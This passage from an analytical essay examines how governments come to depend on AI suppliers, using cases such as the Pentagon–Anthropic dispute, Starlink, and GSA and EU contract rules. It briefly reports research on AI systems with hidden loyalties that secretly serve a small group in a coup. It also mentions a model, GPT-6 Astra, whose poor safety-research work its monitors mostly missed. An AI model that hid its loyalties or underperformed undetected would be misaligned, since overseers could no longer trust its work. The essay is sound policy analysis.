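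Someone could accept the first argument about the contract and still object to the penalties. Someone who likes Anthropic's two limits might also worry about letting suppliers set such limits, because the next company could use the same freedom to insist on something most citizens would oppose. The supposed veto was weak in this case, because Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers when the company held to them. The government's threats also failed, in that Anthropic never agreed to "all lawful uses". Each side gave up the deal instead of giving in, as one would expect when neither depends very heavily on the other.

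### The June 2026 export directive

Foreign governments were in a much weaker position. In June 2026 the US government issued an export directive, after which Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide. Governments abroad that used the models lost access, although they had no dispute with Anthropic or the United States over their use.

Foreign governments' contracts could give them little protection. When Broadcom refused Rijkswaterstaat's terms, a court in The Hague could order the company to help because no American law prevented it from obeying. A foreign court that ordered Anthropic to restore a restricted model would have forced the company to break either the order or US export law, which carries heavy criminal penalties. Commercial contracts also often excuse a supplier from doing something the law forbids. A foreign ministry could in theory ask American judges to overturn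 the directive, but those judges tend to defer to the executive on national security.

These customers' reliance on reaching the models over the internet made things worse, because they had no copies to run once the service stopped. The copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, by contrast, would keep running whatever Anthropic did. Switching to another American developer would restore the function but leave them exposed to the next directive.

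Washington held the leverage in this case. Anthropic made no demand of its foreign customers and had no obvious reason to want to lose them. Washington may not have meant the directive to pressure foreign governments, but the directive showed them that the United States could do so through a private supplier.

### When Starlink's owner decided where it worked

Ukraine's armed forces came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September Musk, acting on his own judgment, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war, and that he would have turned the service on if the US president had ordered it. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had cut off existing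 coverage, but then corrected this to say that the area had never had any.

A more serious allegation came in July 2025, when Reuters reported that Musk had ordered staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during the 2022 counteroffensive, and that Ukrainian troops there suddenly lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Even the undisputed refusal over Crimea goes further than anything in the Anthropic case. Musk decided about one particular operation, while Anthropic's limits covered types of use and the Pentagon knew them in advance. Ukraine had no comparable network and no legal power over an American company. SpaceX and foreign donors also largely paid for the service, so Ukraine could not threaten to take its money elsewhere.

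The US government gained more influence over Starlink service in Ukraine when the Pentagon signed a contract for it in 2023, but Ukraine still depended on the service. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report.

### When Washington could not easily drop SpaceX

The United States' own dependence on SpaceX became clear in June 2025, when Trump and Musk quarreled over the president's budget bill. Trump suggested saving money by ending government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

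The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts to see which they could cancel, and had concluded that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA. Boeing's rival capsule, Starliner, had run into serious trouble on its first crewed flight the year before, and no other company could launch as often as SpaceX.

Musk's threat was clearly leverage in the strict sense, but it is harder to tell whether it worked. SpaceX kept its contracts, but the review suggests that officials would have struggled to cancel them even without the threat. SpaceX also had a lot to lose, because the government was one of its largest customers and licensed its launches. Anthropic never threatened to withdraw Claude and lost its place as a Pentagon supplier anyway. The main difference was that the Pentagon could buy another capable model, while NASA had no ready substitute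 for SpaceX's spacecraft.

### The prosecutor's email account

US sanctions led to trouble between the International Criminal Court in The Hague and one of its suppliers. In February 2025 Trump sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after it issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported that May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

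Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. Both statements can be true, because the court could keep its service while one person lost his account. It is still unclear who made the final decision to disconnect him.

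In either case, sanctions law put pressure on both the supplier and its customer. An American company that serves a sanctioned person risks prosecution, and the court could not protect Microsoft from that. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public body. A substitute for email and word processing was available, but the court began to switch only after it saw how exposed it was.

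### What decided each dispute

| Dispute | Who depended on whom | Was there a substitute? | Who controlled the law? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Each on the other, neither completely | Yes, rival models | US government | The Pentagon turned to rivals, Anthropic kept its limits, and the litigation continues |
| Foreign governments and Anthropic | The governments on Anthropic | Yes, but often from another US firm | US government | The governments lost access |
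| Ukraine and SpaceX | Ukraine on SpaceX | Nothing comparable in 2022 | US government | Musk's decision stood |
| US government and SpaceX | Each on the other, heavily | Very little | US government | Musk withdrew his threat and most contracts survived |
| International Criminal Court and Microsoft | The court on Microsoft | Yes, but it took time to adopt | US government | The prosecutor lost his account, and the court chose another supplier |

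The United States controlled the relevant law in all five cases, so its own suppliers could not simply overrule it. It could exclude Anthropic, restrict the company's exports and make Microsoft wary of serving a sanctioned official. Other governments could write laws, but those laws had limited force against a company under contrary orders from its home state. For most countries, depending on an American AI supplier therefore also means depending on the American government, which may be harder to escape than dependence on the supplier.

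Legal power helped the government much less when it had no alternative supplier. Officials could have cancelled SpaceX's contracts, but they had no practical replacement for launching astronauts. The Pentagon could risk a dispute with Anthropic because several firms sold models of similar ability. If one developer's models became much better than the others, or if a platform such as Maven became the only practical way to use any of them, the US government's position would be closer to the one it had with SpaceX.

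These disputes are probably atypical, because they became public only after one side refused to give way. An official who expects to lose an argument with an essential supplier may never start it, and that concession would not lead to a lawsuit or a post from the president.

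## Could supplier leverage grow into control over government?

In the disputes between 2022 and 2026, some suppliers held to their own terms and one decided where its service would work, but none came to run a government. Control would go much further, with a supplier regularly settling public decisions and no lawful government able to stop it. Capture falls short of that because, although a captured government serves its supplier, a new majority could still change course.

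### The steps from leverage to control

The argument that leverage could grow into control has four steps, and each needs a premise that may be false.

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| One agency depends on a supplier | The agency can't restore the function by other means before the delay does serious harm |
| Many linked functions depend on the same supplier | One firm can withdraw or change the service behind all of them |
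| The supplier influences the rules and budgets that govern it | The officials who set them fear losing the service, and the supplier could afford to withdraw it |
| The state can't act against the supplier | No court, legislature or new government can enforce a decision without the supplier, or build a replacement in spite of it |

There is good evidence that single agencies become dependent, as the Post Office did on Horizon. But the rest of the state can usually rescue one agency with money or a new law. If twenty agencies depend on twenty different suppliers, the government may pay too much, but no firm can threaten more than a small part of its work. The danger grows when agencies share a supplier, which may be hard to see because twenty separate firms could sell products that all run on the same model or cloud.

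A supplier's influence over the rules depends heavily on how long it would take to replace. Suppose a new audit rule is worth $500 million to the public, and losing the supplier's service would cost $20 million a day. If a replacement takes 180 days, a withdrawal would cost $3.6 billion, and the rule is worth passing only if the chance of withdrawal is below about 14 percent. If a replacement takes 20 days, a withdrawal would cost $400 million, and the rule is worth passing even if the supplier is certain to leave. The supplier can influence the decision without making a threat, because officials will guess at the odds that it would leave. Their guess should account for the revenue the supplier would lose and the other customers it would frighten.

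The last step, making leverage permanent, is the hardest for a supplier, because a government under pressure today can start building an alternative and stop depending on the supplier in a few years. Leverage becomes permanent only if the supplier can use it to block the alternative, for example by getting the project's budget cut.

The whole sequence is also less likely than any one part of it. As an invented example, if each step had a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 41 percent. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

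### Business power without threats

Political scientists have long argued that firms can influence governments without threatening them. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom described the "privileged position" of business. In a market economy, private managers decide where to invest and whom to hire. A government can forbid some actions, but it can't easily order managers to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials who want to stay in office need a healthy economy, so they look after business even when nobody lobbies them. *Business and Bureaucracy* (McNaugher, 1980), a critique of Lindblom's book, discusses the resulting "business veto" over policy. *Politics is no Match for Business* finds the same privileged position in the dealings between Elon Musk and the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

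A large AI supplier could hold this position both as an investor and as an operator of government functions. Officials feel the effect of a carmaker closing a factory mainly through the economy and the next election, but they would feel it within days if a supplier stopped running the tax system.

Lindblom thought the defense industry offered a solution, because its firms accepted close government control in return for assured profits. McNaugher largely agreed about the facts but pointed out that the bargain worked because many defense firms had no other customer and the armed services had enough engineers and cost analysts to supervise them. These staffs were so large that they formed a "parallel hierarchy" to the firms' own management. Firms with civilian customers could refuse such supervision. Some smaller suppliers seemed to be leaving defense work partly because of the paperwork, although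 a fall in orders after the Vietnam War probably mattered more. Leading AI developers have plenty of other customers, and few civilian agencies have the staff to supervise them this closely, so a government would find it harder to make Lindblom's bargain with them.

Business influence over government also depends on public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper studied the rules on corporate control in Europe and Japan. He concluded that managers often got to write the rules, less because of campaign donations than because they were better at lobbying and legislators deferred to them. These advantages work best on issues that most voters ignore. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his central claim that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other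 issues.

Government purchases of AI are usually quiet in this sense. Few voters follow data-rights clauses or renewal options, and the supplier often understands them better than anyone else involved. The NHS's contract with Palantir did attract public attention, and ministers promised to end it. But they also extended it by two years, so publicity changed the policy before it could reduce the NHS's dependence on Palantir.

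*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) reviews newer research that treats business power as mutual dependence between a state and particular firms. After the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept making deals with the German carmakers that its economy relied on. A Bavarian bank and BMW were both big German companies, but only BMW was hard for Hungary to do without. By the same reasoning, an AI supplier's power over a government would depend less on its size than on which functions it runs.

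### When a state needs its citizens less

Lindblom and Culpepper wrote about states that needed millions of people to do their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if AI removed that need. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens pay taxes and staff government offices and armies. Even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse orders. Governments of rentier states, which rely on oil or other outside income, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the taxable profit, other states could come to resemble these. Elections might continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring voters.

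Oil is an imperfect comparison, though, because a government that owns its oil fields depends on almost no one. A government that lives on taxes from AI firms and uses their systems to do its work would depend on those firms instead of its citizens. It would no longer have the clerks who could do the work by hand, and its finance ministry would also have a reason not to upset the firms, since they provide its tax revenue.

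Redistribution might not solve this. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that supports its citizens out of AI profits gains economic power over them, while they lose their economic power over the state. Their argument is conceptual, and it doesn't depend on a firm ending up in charge. Power could also shift to rulers, or to institutions that nobody really directs.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a faster route. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, but advanced AI could let a small group act without them. Two of the dangers the paper describes involve suppliers directly. A few people could have exclusive access to systems far more capable than anyone else's, or a system could have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve its official users while secretly serving someone else. In either case, a group could take control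 without slowly building up leverage, because it would not need to bargain with the government. The group might also come from inside the government, with the supplier as a tool or an accomplice. The warnings concern systems more capable and more widely used than today's, and no such coup has occurred.

### When the government gains too

A government may not want to resist its supplier. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue that states and AI firms are not always adversaries and describe cases in which each strengthens the other. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, follows the state's censorship rules, while many government services use its models and officials and state media promote it as a national success. In the United States, the second Trump administration repealed its predecessor's main order on AI safety and backed Stargate, a plan by private firms to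 invest up to $500 billion in AI data centers. Developers welcomed the lighter rules, and the administration could present the developers' growth as national strength.

Such partnerships can outlast the people who made them. Culpepper describes how Irish governments came to depend on investment by American technology firms, while the firms depended on Ireland's tax policies and its support in European negotiations. Their understanding survived decades of political upheaval.

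This makes capture hard to recognize, because no one inside the government is clearly its victim. If a system helps a minister cut waiting times or monitor opponents, the minister has no reason to complain about the firm that supplies it. The harm may fall on citizens, rival firms or a later government. An auditor who interviewed the officials would find them satisfied with the firm and see no sign of a threat.

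The same evidence is consistent with state control of the firm, as in DeepSeek's case. It is easier to tell whether the state or the firm has more power when their interests diverge, perhaps after an election. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of power and often can't establish what a company intended. They also suggest that cooperation that strengthens a state at first may later leave it dependent on the technology to keep governing.

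### The East India Company in Bengal

The most extreme historical case is the East India Company, an English trading firm that ended up governing much of India. In 1764 its army defeated the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II and his allies at Buxar. The next year the emperor granted it the *diwani*, which formally made it his tax collector in Bengal and two neighboring provinces, in return for a fixed yearly payment.

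The nawab, the local ruler, remained responsible for policing and criminal justice, but the Company controlled the money and had the stronger army. In 1772 it took over running the revenue system from Indian deputies. Within ten years of the grant, it had stopped paying the emperor. By the nineteenth century, as Singh and Reuel note, the Company had its own army and governing structure and collected taxes. The revenue mattered most because it paid for the soldiers who protected everything else, and a customer can't threaten to withhold payment from a contractor that collects its income.

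It was Britain that brought the Company under control, decades before it ended Company rule:

| Year | What Parliament did | Years since the revenue grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general and authorized a supreme court in Bengal | 8 |
| 1784 | Put a government board in charge of the Company's political affairs | 19 |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on most trade with India | 48 |
| 1833 | Ended its trading business | 68 |
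| 1858 | Transferred its rule to the Crown | 93 |

Parliament got its first chance to control the East India Company in 1772, when the Company ran short of money and asked for a loan. Parliament later took powers away when the Company's charter came up for renewal, usually every twenty years, but it abolished Company rule only after the great rebellion of 1857. A state can therefore supervise a contractor fairly soon and still need generations to take over the work, partly because the contractor has the staff and the records.

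The Mughal emperor never got back Bengal or the revenues he had handed over, and the contractor's home state took them. Governments that buy AI from abroad may be closer to the emperor's position than to Parliament's. The supplier's home government might restrain the supplier, but it could then use the supplier's leverage over them itself.

The two cases differ greatly. The Company won a war before it got the contract, and it ruled people who had no vote in Britain. Letters between London and Calcutta took months, which made supervision difficult, and many members of Parliament owned Company stock. The 93 years are therefore a poor guide to how long a modern government would need.

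### Force, rivalry and profit

No AI supplier has an army, which is the most obvious reason to doubt that one could gain control over a government. A government can arrest executives, seize data centers and order a firm's bank to freeze its accounts. These powers are a strong defense against open defiance, at least for a government that has the firm on its territory. But soldiers who occupy a data center can't keep a model working or train the next version, so the government would still need engineers willing to help. Force is also little use against quiet influence, such as a supplier's influence over the wording of an audit clause. Force would also become less dependable if the military used the supplier's system to plan its own operations.

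Competition among suppliers is a better defense in ordinary times. If several firms can do the work, none gains much by threatening to withhold it. Culpepper describes how British banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own position once it was clear that the government would impose tough reforms after the financial crisis. A government with several AI suppliers could exploit similar divisions. But rivals may still agree on goals such as weaker liability rules or lighter audits, and officials can't replace all of them even if they can replace any one. Competition therefore protects a state much better against rule by one firm than against capture by an industry.

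Firms may also prefer profit to power. Governing is expensive and brings blame, and most companies would rather be paid to run the benefits system than decide who deserves benefits. That makes a firm less likely to set out to rule, but it could still come to rule without its leaders planning it. The East India Company's directors in London often complained about costly wars of conquest, while their employees in India kept expanding its territory. A profit-seeking firm also has good reason to want control over its own taxes, liability and contracts. In a 2023 paper cited by Singh and Reuel, Coroado does not expect big technology firms to replace states but warns that their wealth may let them "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore political power". Some firms also have owners with other aims. Profit doesn't explain, for example, Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea.

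### Do slow institutions protect the state?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will. Rules, professional norms and inertia slow adoption. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of governing is open-ended, so on this view AI stewardship could take a long time to arrive, and governments would have many chances to notice problems.

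The evidence is mixed. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil gained more than a million users within months, but opening an account is much easier than reorganizing an office around AI. This objection also leaves out that slow institutions are slow to leave suppliers as well as to adopt them. The NHS chose Palantir in 2023 and hopes to leave in 2029. Inertia therefore protects a government best before it adopts a system and helps the supplier afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat institutions as a sufficient safeguard, since they say institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

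In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganize relationships among people. They doubt that even far more capable AI would produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, government will keep employing people who can object or refuse. That would weaken Kulveit and colleagues' argument more than it would weaken the concern about suppliers, because a well-staffed organization can still depend on one. The Post Office had many employees but couldn't run its branches without Fujitsu.

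Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to organize, and conflict to change or even reverse the path. In a small example, Google withdrew from Project Maven after its employees protested, though Palantir then took its place. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that firms grown rich from AI can use their money to shape policy and public opinion, which makes resistance harder. Much of the disagreement is about whether opposition grows as dependence deepens or loses the means to act.

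Expectations could matter as much as opposition. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if procurement officials think a supplier is irreplaceable, they could stop paying for alternatives and rivals could stop bidding, until the belief becomes true. Britain's housing ministry came close to this when it shelved its first plan to replace Palantir's refugee system.

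### Would one central project be safer?

A government could instead build or commission a single AI to do most of its work. No country has tried this, so the comparison is theoretical.

| | Piecemeal delegation | One central project |
|---|---|---|
| When the public can set terms | At hundreds of separate purchases | Before the launch |
| Public attention | Usually low | High at the start |
| Suppliers | Several, though they may share a model or cloud | One firm or consortium |
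| Way back | One function at a time | Replacement of the whole system |
| Reach of a serious fault or hidden loyalty | The functions that use that product | The whole government |

The main advantage of a central project is that the government makes a single decision about the whole arrangement. Before it signs, it can still walk away, and the legislature can demand access to the code, a right to take over the system and an end date. Voters would be paying attention, which by Culpepper's reasoning should weaken the supplier. A government that buys piecemeal never makes such a decision. With twenty four-year contracts, it has an average of five renewals a year, and each may seem too minor for a public debate. Parliament could reopen the East India Company's whole position when one charter came up for renewal, but no single renewal would let a government do that with hundreds of AI contracts.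 Nor is anyone clearly accountable for the contracts as a whole. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make a similar point about systemic risks, where responsibility is spread across so many actors that the usual forms of accountability don't work.

Still, piecemeal delegation is probably safer than one central project while the suppliers remain separate. A government can learn from one bad contract before it signs the next, but a mistake in a central project's founding terms could affect the whole government. A hidden loyalty would also be much more dangerous in a system that ran every state function.

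The worst case may be a mixture of separate purchasing and a central project. Agencies that buy separately can gradually settle on one platform because it makes their systems easier to connect. State functions would then be as concentrated on one platform as under a central project, but the government would never have set terms for it.

### How to tell when leverage has become control

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the role of AI in law, policy and security, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. These measures would help show how far delegation has gone, but most are of little use for judging a supplier's power. A government that runs largely on AI it owns and understands could be less dependent on suppliers than one that uses far less AI but relies on a single firm for its most important work. The conditions below concern the supplier directly.

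| Condition | What an observer would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can replace the service in time | In a timed test without the supplier, an agency can't restore an essential function before serious harm would begin | The agency restores it in time, alone or with a rival |
| Essential functions share one supplier | One firm could stop several of them, such as tax collection, benefits and military planning, through its model, cloud or platform | No firm could stop more than one |
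| Officials give way to keep the service | Records or testimony from several agencies, over several years, show that officials dropped rules, audits or cuts for fear of losing it | They impose the measures and the service continues |
| The supplier's product judges the supplier | Its system drafts the rules, scores the bids or checks the accounts that affect its own future, with no independent check | Auditors repeat the work without it and can overrule it |
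| Legal orders stop working | The supplier defies a court or statute, and the government drops the penalty to keep the service running | The supplier obeys, or loses the work |
| Elections make no difference | A government that promised to replace the supplier, and has the votes and money to do it, still depends on the firm at the end of its term | The new government replaces it |

A failed test and a shared supplier would show only that the firm could exert strong leverage. Years of concessions that harmed the public would point to capture. Control would also require that legal orders and elections could no longer restrain the firm.

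Some of these signs are much easier to see than others. Officials seldom write down that they dropped a rule because they feared a supplier, and those who benefit from the arrangement may not think of it as a concession. A failed attempt to replace the supplier after an election would be stronger evidence, but it would come very late, whereas an agency can run a timed test whenever it likes.

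## What keeps a government able to replace its supplier?

An agency can test at any time whether it could manage without its supplier, but the result depends largely on what the agency arranged years earlier. Many of those arrangements belong in the first contract, because a supplier will concede more before it has won the contract.

### The rules in December 2026

In April 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, which requires most US agencies to guard against vendor lock-in with contract terms on knowledge transfer, pricing and the portability of data and models. That December, OMB added requirements for "unbiased" language models in M-26-04. M-25-22 leaves the exact wording of the contract terms to each agency. It excludes national security systems, so it probably does not cover Maven.

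GSA has written standard wording for the contracts it administers. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a revision in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets a clause take effect before formal rulemaking, and had set no dates for that rulemaking.

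| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies when | A contractor provides or uses AI under a GSA contract | A language model processes government data | The government is buying a product based on a language model |
| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Full compliance | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
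| Supplier's share of shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Up to a cap set for each contract | Up to 25 percent of the order |

GSA's final AI contract clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalog of standing contracts in November. The law firm Bradley (2026), writing when the clause was due to appear in an earlier update, expected existing sellers to have 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts. Because GSA buys for the whole government, it could set a deadline that a single agency buying a chatbot could hardly impose.

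The European Union's Data Act has given cloud customers a legal right to leave their provider since September 12, 2025. The provider can demand at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days. If that is not technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once. Providers may charge no more than their own costs for the switch, and from January 12, 2027 they may charge nothing, even for moving the data out.

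The provider's duties depend on what it sells. A firm that rents out basic computing must help the customer reach "functional equivalence" on the new service. Sellers of cloud software must offer open interfaces and export the data in a common format, but they don't have to make a rival's product work as well as their own. Services built mainly for one customer, which governments often buy, are exempt from several of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules further for older custom contracts.

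### Data and interfaces that a rival can use

Portability reduces the part of the switching cost that comes from translating records and reconnecting systems. GSA's March draft described portability in unusual detail. It required exported data to keep its structure and be good enough for "accurate and complete ingestion and reconstruction" in another system, and it barred suppliers from using proprietary formats that "create vendor dependencies". The June revision also called for open export formats and documented interfaces, according to Alston & Bird.

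In the earlier example of twenty linked functions, moving one function cost $62 million, including $38 million for its links. If open interfaces halved the cost of each link, the total would fall to $43 million, but the agency would still have to retrain its staff and rebuild its workflows.

Open formats have drawbacks, since suppliers have to maintain them and a format that every product can read may not support what one product does best. The best evidence that open formats work comes from Denmark, where municipalities used common specifications to break a monopoly, though it took about a decade.

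The usual failure is that nobody has tested whether the exported data can be loaded into another system. A file can satisfy the contract and still lack the permissions or the notes that explain what each field means. The law can also let a customer leave sooner than the customer can find a replacement. The Data Act's normal limits add up to about three months, while British ministers expect the tender for the NHS platform alone to take 18 months. The act would also have done little to help the Dutch agency Rijkswaterstaat against Broadcom, because their dispute was over software licenses rather than a cloud service.

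### Exit plans that someone has tried

A tested exit plan reduces the supplier's leverage because the agency is less vulnerable to a threat of sudden withdrawal and has a better idea of what leaving would cost. In the earlier example, the agency that overestimated this cost could overpay by $16 million over a four-year term, so even an expensive test could be worth it.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires European banks to keep exit plans for the technology services behind their critical functions and to test those plans sufficiently. Published cases of a government running an essential AI function without its supplier as a test are hard to find, so the evidence comes mostly from agencies that were actually leaving a supplier, such as the Food and Drug Administration when it moved its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini.

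When AI developers retire a model, they unintentionally give their customers some practice at switching. Zava (2026) reports in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that Anthropic told developers on September 30 that it would retire one version of Claude on November 30, 61 days later. An agency that has to test the successor anyway could run a rival's model through the same cases for little extra money.

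GSA's clause gives agencies time to switch models. Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. But many agencies buy through an integrator, which doesn't control when the developer retires a model. The integrator only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) had argued that integrators can't guarantee what they don't control in the model. That is fair, but the agency is left with no firm commitment from either the integrator or the developer.

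Tests can also mislead. A drill on a quiet day with the best engineers present will make leaving the supplier look easier than it is, and a backup on the same cloud as the main system will fail if that cloud does.

### Owning the custom work and the tests

When an agency adapts a product to its needs, it makes an investment that the supplier can later exploit to demand better terms. Under GSA's March draft, the government would own everything developed specifically for it, including fine-tuned models (models given extra training for its tasks), but the supplier would keep the underlying model. The agency could therefore own a fine-tuned model and be unable to run it, because a fine-tuned version of a closed model usually works only with the developer's original. Written instructions, cleaned data and records of corrected answers are more useful to own, since the agency can use them to adapt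 another model.

A government that legally owns its data and custom work also needs a copy of them. At the end of a contract, the final clause requires the supplier to delete both permanently, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects secrets, but an agency that forgets to export its work first could lose its fallback.

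The agency's test cases may be the most valuable thing it can own, because they reduce the supplier's advantage in knowledge. The final clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system its staff use. The supplier must also report any material loss of quality or weakening of safeguards within seven days of identifying it. The agency still needs its own tests because a supplier can't report a fault it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's monitors, for example, mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research.

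Good test sets take experts' time, and they go out of date as the work changes. The March draft let the government keep its tests secret. Secrecy stops a supplier from training a model to pass the tests, but it makes it harder for an honest supplier to find the fault. Agencies should also keep their tests outside the supplier's products. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on November 30, the same day Anthropic retired its model.

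### Paying for a second supplier

Keeping two suppliers for one function reduces the harm that either could do by withdrawing or raising its price. The theory suggests that this makes the government more independent more than it saves money. Suppose a second supplier, already connected and doing a little of the work, adds $2 million a year to the cost of the $10 million system in the earlier example, but cuts the cost of switching from $24 million to $6 million. The highest renewal price falls from $16 million a year to $11.5 million. But bidders who expect to earn less at renewal offer a smaller discount at the start, so the first price rises from $4 million a year to $8.5 million.

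| | One supplier | With a second on standby |
|---|---|---|
| First four years | $16 million | $34 million |
| Next four years | $64 million | $46 million |
| Standby cost | None | $16 million |
| Total | $80 million | $96 million |

The extra $16 million is a kind of insurance premium. It may be well worth paying for a function that can't stop, but wasted on one like sorting letters. Paying it also makes it harder for a supplier to demand weaker audits or other concessions, which the table doesn't include.

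The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence for keeping more than one supplier, because the Pentagon could turn to other developers when it disliked Anthropic's terms. A second supplier gives less protection than it appears to if both products run on the same cloud, or if both contractors resell the same model. For other governments, two American developers are also subject to the same US export rules.

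### Engineers on the government's side

All of these measures depend on people who can read an export, write a test and tell whether a supplier's estimate is reasonable. In-house engineers reduce how much more the supplier knows than the government, and if they could build a replacement, they also limit what the supplier can charge. Britain's housing ministry replaced Palantir's refugee system, which shows that an in-house team can build a replacement for a single scheme.

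Twelve engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost a single department $2.4 million a year, nearly a quarter of the system's $10 million annual price. Twenty departments could share them for $120,000 each, although a shared team would know less about each department's work.

A shared team is also easy to close, as GSA did with 18F, because no department sees it as its own and nothing stops working immediately. The damage comes later, when an agency has to renew a contract and nobody can tell it whether it could switch suppliers.

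### A public model as a spare

If an agency has its own copy of an open-weight model, the developer cannot withdraw, change or reprice that copy. With a public model, a government or university can also decide what the next version should be.

Switzerland has built an AI model that agencies could fall back on if they lost their supplier. In September 2025, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training data and code under a license that allows commercial use. The first version did not match the leading commercial models, but a fallback only has to do the essential part of a job until the agency finds something better.

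Contractors need not apply the foreign-control requirements in GSA's final clause to a "fully open" model, meaning one whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public. Apertus seems to fit that definition, but a model with only its weights public does not. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can look for signs of tampering in published training data, though nobody can read all 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, used to train Apertus.

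A public model still costs money every year, because someone has to train new versions, fix security problems and pay for the hardware agencies would run it on in an emergency. Apertus also depended on a foreign supplier, since the supercomputer that trained it uses Nvidia's chips. A public model is most likely to fail through neglect, and it isn't a fallback for an agency until someone has tried it on that agency's real cases.

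### Can a state own the layer between model and decision?

Wei and Shu propose a design for military systems that combines several of these measures. Commercial models would produce analysis, but the state would own the software that assigns each task to a model, checks the answer against its rules and records what happened. A designated person or institution would have to approve any consequential action. The models would send their answers in a common format, so that the rest of the system would not depend on the peculiarities of any one product.

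Suppose an army's AI logistics planner handles 400 resupply requests a day. The army accesses the model over a network, and the developer withdraws it at midnight.

If an army's planning system is built around one model, planning stops when that model becomes unavailable. Engineers can connect a rival model by the next morning, but they had put some of the army's rules, such as keeping two days of fuel in reserve, into instructions tuned to the old model. The rival may follow those instructions badly, and nobody has tested it on them.

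In Wei and Shu's design, the state's software detects that the model has stopped answering and looks up which other models have passed the army's tests. A second model has passed the tests for 300 of the requests, which are routine deliveries on safe roads. This model proposes a route, a load and an arrival time for each delivery. The state's software rejects any plan that would break the fuel rule or send a truck over a bridge too weak to carry it. An officer then approves or changes the remaining plans, and the log records which model proposed each plan.

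The other 100 requests involve roads under fire. The second model hasn't passed its tests for those, so the requests go to human planners. If each planner can handle 12 a day, the army needs nine. The software can keep the rules in force overnight, but it can't do the work of planners who have left. If the army has kept only four, they will finish 48 requests a day, and the backlog will grow by 52 a day until the army approves another model or finds more planners.

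Wei and Shu have not tested the design. A common format also can't make models equivalent. Two models may both output 80 percent confidence when one is right far more often than the other, so the army would need to test each one separately. The state's software also can't remove a refusal that the developer trained into a model, so it can only send the task elsewhere.

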